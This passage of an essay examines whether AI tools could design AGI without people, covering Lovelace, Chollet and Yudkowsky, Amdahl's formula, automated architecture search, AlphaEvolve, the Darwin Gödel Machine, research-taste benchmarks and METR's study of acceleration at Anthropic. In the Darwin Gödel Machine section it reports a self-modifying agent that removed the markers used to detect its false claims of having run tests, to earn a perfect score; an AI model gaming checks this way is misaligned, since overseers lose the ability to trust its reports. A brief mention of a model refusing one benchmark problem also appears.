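Developers have released stronger models since then, so Lattner's criticisms may be out of date. But the project showed that the new source code no longer has to come from a person. It is harder to say whether the new ideas still have to come from people, because a textbook compiler uses techniques that people had already worked out.

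### Whose idea was it?

As a young man, Whitworth worked in a shop that made parts for one of Charles Babbage's calculating machines. Babbage later designed the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that he never finished. Ada Lovelace wrote in her 1843 notes on the Engine that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

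The main objection to the tool analogy is that in every case of tools making better tools, a person with general intelligence decided what to make and judged the result. A lathe has no goal of making a better lathe and no idea of what one would be like. The history of tools may therefore show that general intelligence was always involved, not that it is unnecessary.

Turing answered Lovelace's objection in 1950 by saying that machines often took him by surprise. He admitted that this was largely because he predicted their behavior hastily and made mistakes. Such surprise is weak evidence against her objection, since a more careful person would have predicted the result.

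Deutsch applies the objection to AI that makes money. When Patel asked him in 2022 about a program that learns from financial history and earns a trillion dollars on the stock market, he replied with the example of a "dumb arbitrage machine" that makes a fortune by looking for trades too complicated for anyone else to attempt. Arbitrage means profiting from price differences, such as those between markets. According to Deutsch, the fortune came from the inventor's idea of how to search for the trades, not from the machine, just as the value of the first paperclip lay in the idea of a paperclip.

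This seems right about a machine that carries out a plan its inventor understood, but it is less clear when the inventor didn't foresee the result. In *I wrote a full optimizing compiler in a week with AI*, Paul Biggar lists the optimizations in his compiler and says of one group that he has "no idea what these do". Those optimizations can't have been his ideas, but they may not have been the machine's either. Compiler engineers have used and published such techniques for years, and a language model could have learned them from those publications.

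AlphaGo Zero, the version of DeepMind's Go program that learned without human games, is a better test because nobody already knew the strategies it found. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In three days of playing against itself, it went from nothing to a level far above the best human players, who had centuries of other people's games to learn from. Its developers had the very good idea of learning by self-play, but they couldn't have taught anyone to play like that. If we credit them with every strategy the program found, we should also credit a chess champion's victories to whoever taught him the rules.

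Patel made a similar point about AlphaZero, and Deutsch partly agreed. He said a machine could work things out for itself "in chess, but not in the economy". Arbitrage captures only a small part of an economy's value. Most of it comes from new knowledge, such as the idea that a smartphone would be worth having when most people think it won't work, and Deutsch holds that no AI short of AGI could have such an idea. This last claim rests on his view that people have explanatory universality and narrow AI doesn't, and the trading machine example gives no new reason to accept the claim or the view.

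Who deserves credit for a design is also a separate question from what the machine can do. Suppose someone writes a short program, leaves it running and comes back to find a working design for an AGI. The program would have done something that is impossible according to the bootstrapping argument, even if, as Deutsch could say, the design came from the programmer's idea of how to search.

A more useful way to tell (a) from (b) is to ask how much the person had to know. Whitworth had to know what flatness is and how to test for it, but not where any high spots were. AlphaGo Zero's developers had to know the rules of Go, but no strategy. Lenat, by contrast, had to go through Eurisko's results every morning and throw out the bad ones. If someone could state a test for general intelligence that was as precise as the rules of Go and practical to run millions of times, a machine might design one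 without human ideas about how minds work. The objection that a person always supplies the intelligence would then be true only in the sense that a person supplied the test.

### People and their tools as one system

Some people see the person and the tool as a single capable unit, so they reject the question of which one did the work. The engineer Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, built a research program on this idea in the 1960s and called it a bootstrapping strategy. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he explained in his 1968 demonstration that his team was building the system for its own everyday use. Better tools would make the team better at building tools. The team was to change its working methods, organization and even vocabulary along with the technology. The aim was to "augment rather than automate" people.

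Engelbart used the word "bootstrapping" for a process that involves people in every round, while the bootstrapping argument is about a system that works without them.

In *Fund UberTool?*, the economist Robin Hanson later asked the reader to consider investing in UberTool Corp, an imaginary company that takes the strategy to its limit. It has found a set of tools that improve one another, and it plans to keep the main improvements to itself while its tool developers become more and more productive. Engelbart's laboratory came about as close as anyone has to trying this. It produced the mouse and early versions of hypertext and video conferencing, but it did not race ahead of everyone else, and other companies eventually sold these inventions around the world.

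Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, thinks that groups of people with computers already do what an intelligence explosion requires, yet no explosion has followed. Intel's engineers, for example, use computers to design faster chips, which go into the computers they use to design the next chips. Magnus Vinding, a philosopher, makes a similar point about the economy as a whole. Machines have long helped to design and build other machines, so AI that does so would continue an old process.

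Naam also tried to quantify the difficulty, in a passage that the essayist Gwern quotes. He supposes that the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, as some calculations in chemistry grow with the square of the number of particles. He concludes that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only an AI 70% as intelligent as itself. Twice the ability gives a design √2, or 1.41, times as intelligent, and 1.41 is about 70% of 2.

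Naam's calculation assumes that a team with an intelligence of 1 can design only a mind with an intelligence of 1, but in his own example the team has just designed one with an intelligence of 2. If we keep his square law and start from what the team actually achieved, an AI with an intelligence of 2 can design one with 2 × √2, or 2.83, in the same time. The next reaches 3.36, and the series levels off at 4. Each machine is more intelligent than its maker, but by a shrinking margin. Naam would still be right that there is no explosion, but his square law wouldn't prevent AGI if AGI required an intelligence below 4.

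François Chollet, who wrote the AI software library Keras, took the idea of a combined system furthest in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the 2017 essay to which Yudkowsky was replying. "We are our tools," he wrote, arguing that our ability to design AI is mostly outside our brains, in books, computers, mathematics and the work of other people. A clever person born 10,000 years ago would have had few ways to use that intelligence. Chollet thinks that no individual person can design an intelligence greater than their own, and that no individual AI will either. He expects civilization to do it over a long time, using each generation of AI to help develop the next.

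Yudkowsky replies that this relies on a general rule that no single agent can get much further with a problem than civilization can. The rule is false for chess and Go, so Chollet needs to explain why it should hold for designing AI. Yudkowsky also points out that Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters, so many people working together can't necessarily outthink one very capable person. People share their thoughts slowly, through speech and writing, and a machine connected directly to its own tools might not be slowed in this way.

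The examples from games are good evidence against the general rule, but they may not apply to AI design, which lacks the fixed rules of Go and may require expensive experiments. Kasparov had also learned chess from the same civilization that produced his opponent.

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what a machine would do once it was already general, but Chollet's view also poses a problem for the bootstrapping argument. If no single human brain could design an AGI, then general intelligence isn't enough to design one, and a language model's failure to do so alone would not show that it lacked general intelligence.

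AI research today needs both people and computers, but it doesn't follow that their roles are equal. If the computers disappeared, research would stop until people built new ones, as they once did from scratch. So far, nothing has shown that computers could replace the people.

### The share of the work that tools do

A formula from computer engineering helps to show how far the analogy with tools can go. Gene Amdahl proposed the idea behind it in 1967, to work out how much a program gains from running partly on many processors at once. Suppose that tools can do a share p of the work, that they do it s times as fast as people, and that people do the rest at their usual speed. If the whole job used to take one year, the people's part still takes 1 − p years and the tools' part takes p/s. The job as a whole is therefore faster by a factor of

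1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

| Share done by tools (p) | Tools 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |

When p is 0.9, the gain stays below 10 however fast the tools are, because people still need a tenth of a year to do their tenth of the work. This may be why Engelbart's laboratory didn't get far ahead of the rest of the world. If a programmer spends a fifth of the day typing, pointing and moving text around, a perfect mouse and editor make the programmer at most 1.25 times as productive, because the thinking takes as long as before.

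The formula also explains why automation can be hard to notice for the people doing the job. If p is 0.9 and the tools are 100 times as fast, the human work takes up about 92% of the job's new, shorter duration. People may feel that they are doing nearly everything, although the tools have taken over nine-tenths of the original work.

Two of Yudkowsky's guesses show where the formula is too simple. He thought that giving AI researchers processors a thousand times as fast might speed up progress by a factor of 5 at most, while speeding up the researchers' brains a thousand times might speed it up by a factor of 50. Taken at face value, these figures give a p of 0.80 for the processors and 0.98 for the brains. These can't both be shares of the same fixed workload, because they add up to 1.78. Both guesses could still be right, because people adapt. Yudkowsky expected the faster researchers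 to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. The formula assumes a fixed mix of work, so it can underestimate the gain from a tool that lets people work differently.

Everything people have made with tools is a case of p below 1. These cases support the prediction that AI will speed up the work of building AGI, perhaps enormously, and no impossibility result in the previous sections counts against that prediction. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, observes that even the strongest formal results against unaided self-improvement do not restrict limited self-improvement with human direction.

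The bootstrapping argument concerns the last row of the table, where p is exactly 1. There the formula assumes that tools can do every part of the job, which the argument denies. If tools can't do some part and nobody else does it, the job never finishes. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 removes nine-tenths of the human work, but the remaining hundredth of the job might be the part that requires general intelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly requires anyone who describes a self-improving system to specify how much people are involved and where. If people are needed for one percent of the time, it matters whether they spend it restocking supplies or deciding what to try next.

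Someone could reply that p has been rising for decades and that machines can now do many tasks people once thought beyond them, such as playing Go. That is some reason to expect the remaining tasks to be automated too. But engineers usually start with the tasks that are easiest to specify, so the ones left aren't a fair sample, and even an excellent record on the first 99% could be a poor guide to the last 1%.

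Progress could also become very fast without p ever reaching 1. If each generation of tools halved the share of the work left to people, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the upper limit on the speed-up would double each time, from 10 to 20 to 40. After ten halvings, the limit would exceed 10,000, and people would be doing about 0.01% of the original work. A defender of the bootstrapping argument could accept all of this and predict only that the work would stall if those people stopped working.

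## AI systems that do AI research, and whether they could find a new approach

Nobody has yet tested whether an AI laboratory's work would stall without people. But over the past ten years researchers have automated larger and larger parts of AI design, and it is fairly clear which parts they still do themselves.

### Searching for a layout

In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google had one neural network design others. The designing network, which they called a controller, described each new network layer by layer. A program built that network, trained it to recognize small pictures and measured its accuracy on pictures it had not seen. That accuracy was the controller's reward, so the controller gradually learned to describe better networks. After 12,800 designs, the best had an error rate of 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than that of a comparable network designed by people.

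For each layer, the controller picked the height, width and number of filters, which are small pattern detectors that a network slides across a picture. It had four options for each, which gives 64 combinations per layer. A network of fifteen layers therefore has 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, possible designs, even without the extra connections that the controller could add between layers. All of them are image recognizers of a familiar type, trained by a method that Zoph and Le chose. The search could not propose a new way to learn, however long it ran. The bootstrapping argument is right about this system, and the invariant is the type of network and the training method.

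The search may also have contributed less than it seemed to. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found in 2019 that picking designs at random, with a shortcut for training them, did about as well as the leading search methods. This suggests much of the credit belonged to the people who decided which designs the search could consider.

Esteban Real and colleagues, also at Google, removed most of these restrictions in 2020 with a system called AutoML-Zero. It mutated small programs made of elementary mathematical operations, such as multiplying two lists of numbers, and kept the ones best at learning to sort pictures into two classes. The programs started out empty, but the search still found two-layer neural networks that learn by small corrective steps, much as language models do in training.

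*The Prospect of AGI* and its companion essay claim that no deductive system could have come up with induction. AutoML-Zero only follows rules and draws random numbers, but it came up with a procedure that generalizes from examples. However, people had in effect set it up to search for a learner by writing the test and dividing each program into parts for setup, prediction and learning. It also only rediscovered methods that people had used since the 1980s.

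### Programs that rewrite programs

Random mutations are mostly useless, and a language model can propose better ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works this way. A person supplies a program, marks the part to improve and writes a second program that scores the results. Gemini models read earlier attempts and their scores, then suggest edits. AlphaEvolve runs each edited program and uses the better ones as starting points for the next round.

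AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 needed when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centers. It made one routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

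In that last case, a model helped to train its own successors, but the loop is weak. The routine presumably took only about a twentieth of the training time. If each later generation cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations. A faster routine performs the same calculation as the old one, so on its own it makes the next model cheaper to train rather than more capable, like the compiler that compiles itself.

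The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced the same month, is a coding agent that changes its own abilities. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read and edit files and run commands. In each round, the system picks one of its earlier versions, looks at a problem that version failed to solve, and has it rewrite its own software. The system then gives the new version a programming test. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20%, and 30.7% of a test in several programming languages, up from 14.2%.

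The Darwin Gödel Machine's most useful changes to itself were practical. Later versions could view part of a file, replace a specific piece of text, and try several solutions before choosing one. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and her colleagues replaced the proof with a test, so their system could accept useful changes even when nobody could prove they would help. They also let it return to old versions that had scored badly, and it did worse when they made it always build on the latest version.

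However, the system learned to get more out of a language model that never changed, and a fixed model presumably has a limit. The system could also cheat on its tests. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked it to stop claiming to have run tests that it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect false claims, much as Eurisko's heuristic had put its own name on other heuristics' discoveries.

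### Choosing the experiments

In all these systems, people decided what counted as a good result, and the machine could try thousands of candidates. Training a large model is too expensive to repeat thousands of times, so researchers have to choose their experiments carefully. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well language models choose experiments compared with people.

They wrote eight new research problems and gave each contestant, human or machine, 40 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. The contestants only described experiments in words, and the same coding model carried them out for everyone, so skill at programming made little difference. In a sample problem that they left out of the test, the contestant has to pick 500 million word fragments from a pool of about five billion, in nine languages, to train a small language model. The pool has 1.47 billion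 fragments of Chinese, including a lot of spam and cookie notices, but only 12 million of Zulu. The score depends equally on all nine languages, so the contestant must decide how strictly to filter and how often to repeat the Zulu.

At least two of 24 experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. A model scored 2 if it needed 20 hours of computing to match what the best expert reached in 40. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight problems and averaged 2.3 on the other seven (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

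Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency in reaching good answers has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final answers, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Whether the models could find a new approach to AI probably depends more on the improvement in quality than on the gain in efficiency.

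Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a language model sort 540 of the models' final entries into four classes: standard recipes with adjusted settings, combinations of known parts, known parts with a structural change, and entries with at least one part that appears nowhere in the literature. The last class was empty, and it stayed empty when they added about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient runs, including failed ones.

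The human experts didn't invent anything either, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that language models can't invent. Of the experts' entries, 20% were adjusted recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% had a structural change. Forty hours on a problem with a clear score may be a bad setting for invention. The result still shows that the rapid improvement since December came from better use of known ideas, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the improvement may slow if further progress requires new ones.

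In a second experiment, which bears more directly on the bootstrapping argument, the researchers hid the scoring method and the practice test on four of the problems, making the task closer to real research. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems the drop could be chance, and the experts it was compared with had been able to see their scores. In almost every run the model built its own test rather than drifting, as a system without an external signal might. It often used public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly tested itself on some of its training data that it had set aside, and the results often predicted its real score badly. So at least one non-general system can make a partial substitute for a missing test, and newer models seem to be better at it.

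People kept one advantage. The strongest experts first repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments. A researcher who mistakes luck for progress can base a long series of experiments on an improvement that isn't real.

### Judging ideas

TasteVal's contestants didn't choose the problems. Choosing a problem worth a year of work is a different skill, and nobody can score it in ten minutes. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar skill by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better.

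Baig and colleagues first had to find out whether experts agree. Initially, one researcher's preference matched those of others 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues dropped judgments made without strong confidence. The team then kept only the 92 comparisons with a large difference in score, on which they estimate that human researchers agree 77% of the time.

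The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing on that many pairs has a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so even this score is only about two standard deviations better than chance. Almost all the other models were closer to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at practical tasks.

The test measures agreement with experts, which can differ from being right. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, and a model with better judgment than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Language models also wrote the proposals, so the test gives little evidence of how models would judge a very unusual human idea. Still, the contrast with TasteVal is what the more careful version of premise (2) predicts. Models did well where experiments could correct them and little better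 than chance where they had only judgment to rely on.

### Inside a laboratory

The broadest evidence comes from Anthropic, which uses its own models to build the next ones. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, studied the company for eleven weeks in 2026. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR reviewed internal test results, computing records, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

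These figures are uncertain. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the finding rests largely on tasks with clear answers, and messier work may have sped up less. Outsiders can check only some of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative.

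Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in the rate of AI progress at a company whose machines write most of its code implies a much larger change in how fast its researchers work. Progress in AI comes partly from using more computing power and partly from better methods. Let c and m be the old growth rates from each, so that the total was c + m. If the total doubles while the growth from computing stays the same, better methods must now supply c + 2m, which is 2 + c/m times as much as before. That is 2.5 times if computing used to contribute half as much as methods, and 3 times if the two contributed equally.

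Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that doubling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. She roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers work ten times as fast as they would without AI, and notes that the company's staff informally estimate about twelve times. She stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

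If the tenfold figure is right, the speed-up formula implies that AI does at least nine-tenths of what the researchers used to do. That would strongly support claim (a), that tools help people to build AGI. It wouldn't establish (b), because people still choose the goals and AI is speeding up their research. It also gives little support to the bootstrapping argument, since language models are far too broad to show what a narrow system can do. The record does show that the human share of the work has shrunk a great deal without the work stalling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would keep the pace from rising further.

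### Programmers before truck drivers

People expected machines to acquire these skills in a different order. Hall wrote in 2007 that, by any reasonable extrapolation, early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He had good reason to think so, because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. The computer scientist Lou Steinberg had told him that it lagged because a useful request for a program is much shorter than the program. Whoever writes the program has to fill in the gaps, and that can take any kind of knowledge about the world.

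Language models got that knowledge from text before anyone had built a competent artificial secretary. They also had a huge supply of existing code to learn from, and a computer can run a program to see whether it works. Driving has been harder. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about fifty hours. Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation, and its cars still sometimes drive in circles.

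Hall's forecast was about human-level AIs, and people disagree about whether any exist. But his assumption that programming would come late was wrong. This weakens the premise that designing an AGI takes the full human range of abilities, because programming is a large part of the job and didn't require that full range.

Hall made another prediction that is harder to dismiss, that unlimited self-improvement would have to wait until there was a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists. TasteVal suggests that models have reached that level at planning experiments on problems someone else has set, but TASTE suggests that they have not reached it at judging which proposals are worth pursuing.

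### A different kind of machine

Even if language models will never be AGI, however large they get, they might still discover how to build it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, accepts that they will never be AGI but doubts that they could discover how to build it.

Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to come from somebody reverse-engineering or reinventing the way human brains learn. He calls the result brain-like AGI, and thinks it will rely on reinforcement learning and planning much more than on imitating text. His main evidence is that people invented mathematics and science over the centuries with no one to imitate, no textbooks to begin with and no proof checkers. He thinks that language models will never match a brain at some abilities, and that they struggle more the further a task takes them from their training data. He accepts that they may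 keep improving, just as chess engines are still getting better at chess.

An obvious remedy is to let a model think about a subject, write down its conclusions and then train on them. Byrnes expects this to work for a while and then go wrong, because training would entrench the model's mistakes, and the model would reason confidently from them and make more. Something similar happened to R-Zero when it graded its own mathematics.

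His critics answer that humanity also accumulates knowledge by writing down its conclusions, mistakes included, and teaching them to the next generation. A million copies of a model, they say, could each spend a week doing real work, run experiments, and pass on the results that held up. This is a good reply where experiments are available, but it is less convincing for the early stages of a new theory, when nobody knows what to measure.

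If Byrnes is right, language models could write the code for a brain-like AGI and run the tests, but they would contribute little to the central idea. This is in some tension with his view that once people understand in outline how the brain learns, they will be able to fill in the details quickly, because about 100,000 neuroscience papers already describe them. Language models are good at finding and combining the useful parts of a large literature, and some of the clues to the outline may be in those papers too.

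Byrnes also thinks very little work would remain after the breakthrough. He guesses that once the new approach does anything impressive that language models can't, it will take between zero and thirty person-years to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially everything. Others have estimated that this stage would take millions of person-years. Thirty researchers would do thirty person-years of work in one year. If they worked ten times as fast, they would finish in about five weeks, saving less than eleven months. On this view, the timing of AGI depends almost entirely on when somebody has the idea, and progress in language models gives little warning of when that will be.

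Critics of this part of the argument expect a weaker version of the new approach to come first. They argue that evolution built the brain through a series of changes that were each useful, so an incomplete copy should be useful too, and developers could combine it with language models. They also point to Go programs, which took years to progress from good amateur to champion level. Byrnes replies that the incomplete versions would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would be impressed until the work was nearly finished. Engineers also need not build the parts in the order that evolution did. The steam engine developed through many working stages, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may find that it doesn't run until the last part is in.

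### How long a new idea takes

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander disputes the common view that if AGI needs a new approach, it must be far off. He assumes for the sake of argument that language models can never be AGI, and asks how long a new approach would take to arrive.

His estimate uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its simplest form, if t years have passed since the last breakthrough of a given size, the chance of having to wait more than another s years is

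t / (t + s).

The transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, dates from 2017, so t is 9. The chance of waiting more than another nine years is 9/18, or one half. The chance of waiting more than three is 9/12, which leaves a 25% chance of a comparable breakthrough within three years. If AGI needs something as big as modern deep learning, which Scott Alexander dates to 2010, then t is 16 and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Many people who think language models can lead to AGI expect it to take about that long anyway.

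With t = 9, the same formula also gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years. The estimate also depends on how fundamental the missing idea is. Neural networks go back to the 1950s, so if AGI needed a replacement for them, the 25% point would be more than twenty years away. Scott Alexander thinks AGI is unlikely to need one because the brain is a neural network. The rule also only estimates when the next breakthrough of a certain size will come, and that breakthrough might not be the one AGI requires. Deep learning and the transformer were both breakthroughs, but the skeptics think neither was enough.

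Scott Alexander considers his figures an upper bound on the wait, since AI now has far more researchers than it did in 2017 and may soon have artificial ones as well. He also thinks a new approach would catch up quickly. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to build up their computing power, and they now have it. He expects laboratories to already have proposals for new approaches, which they will try as soon as larger language models stop bringing improvements. A quick recovery is plausible if the right proposal already exists and only needs a trial, but his argument gives no reason to expect one if nobody has thought of the right approach yet.

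### The people betting on something else

Investors are already paying for some of those trials. Transformer reports that Yann LeCun left Meta and started AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion. He wants machines that plan by predicting what will happen in an abstract summary of the world, instead of predicting the next word or pixel. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, where he hopes to reach superintelligence through trial and error, without human data.

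Yuan Cao, who used to work at DeepMind, agrees most closely with the bootstrapping argument. He compares a language model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data but always has holes, and he thinks truly new ideas lie in those holes. His company, Unreasonable Labs, therefore combines language models with explicit networks of concepts that can change after training. As a demonstration, the company asked its system for a printable sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system proposed a layered structure like a butterfly's wing. Claude Opus 4.8 designed something similar when Transformer's writer and editor gave it the problem, and scientists have been publishing papers on such structures for decades. This shows how hard it is to tell a new idea from one that the judges haven't come across.

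Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has estimated about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organization Convergent Research, says language models might supply them. For example, he says a model that can't learn continually from experience "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher." He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks it will be too hard for language models to get outside the current approach. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two.

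### What each answer does to a forecast

Anyone who thinks language models are enough can extrapolate. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into a forecasting model built by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Its estimate of the chance that better research judgment alone would set off a self-accelerating process rose from 51% to 88%. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

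Jaffe and Sherburn also call their own figures naive extrapolations. The calculation assumes that the parts of research judgment they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the part they did. Byrnes would reject that assumption, and the TASTE results so far give it little support. A second model estimates when progress becomes self-sustaining, and its result depends on removing people altogether. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only under the more optimistic half of the estimates, and then only if experiments take up less than about 30% of spending.

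If a new approach is necessary, the forecast depends on how much of the search for it language models can do. Lindy's Law gives a median wait of nine years. For illustration, we can suppose that this means nine years of work at the old pace, and that AI does its share ten times as fast as people would.

| Share of the search that language models can do | Time until someone finds the new approach |
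|---|---|
| None | 9 years |
| Half | 5 years |
| Nine-tenths | 1.7 years |
| All | 0.9 years |

Byrnes's view belongs near the top of the table, and the view that automated researchers are a year or two away belongs near the bottom. Both rows are based on the assumption that language models will never be AGI, but they are about eight years apart. So a person can be right about the limits of language models and still be badly wrong about when AGI will arrive.

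Developers could get some evidence about the size of that share by training a language model only on material written before 2017, letting it run experiments, and seeing whether it comes up with the transformer. The transformer's designers built on a technique called attention, which translation programs already used, and removed most of the components around it. In TasteVal's classification, that might count as a structural change to known parts rather than an invention, and the leading models have begun to make such changes. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the model would have less text to train on and might just be weaker. A success would show that a language model can find a new approach at least as important as the one it was built on, provided nobody had told it where to look.
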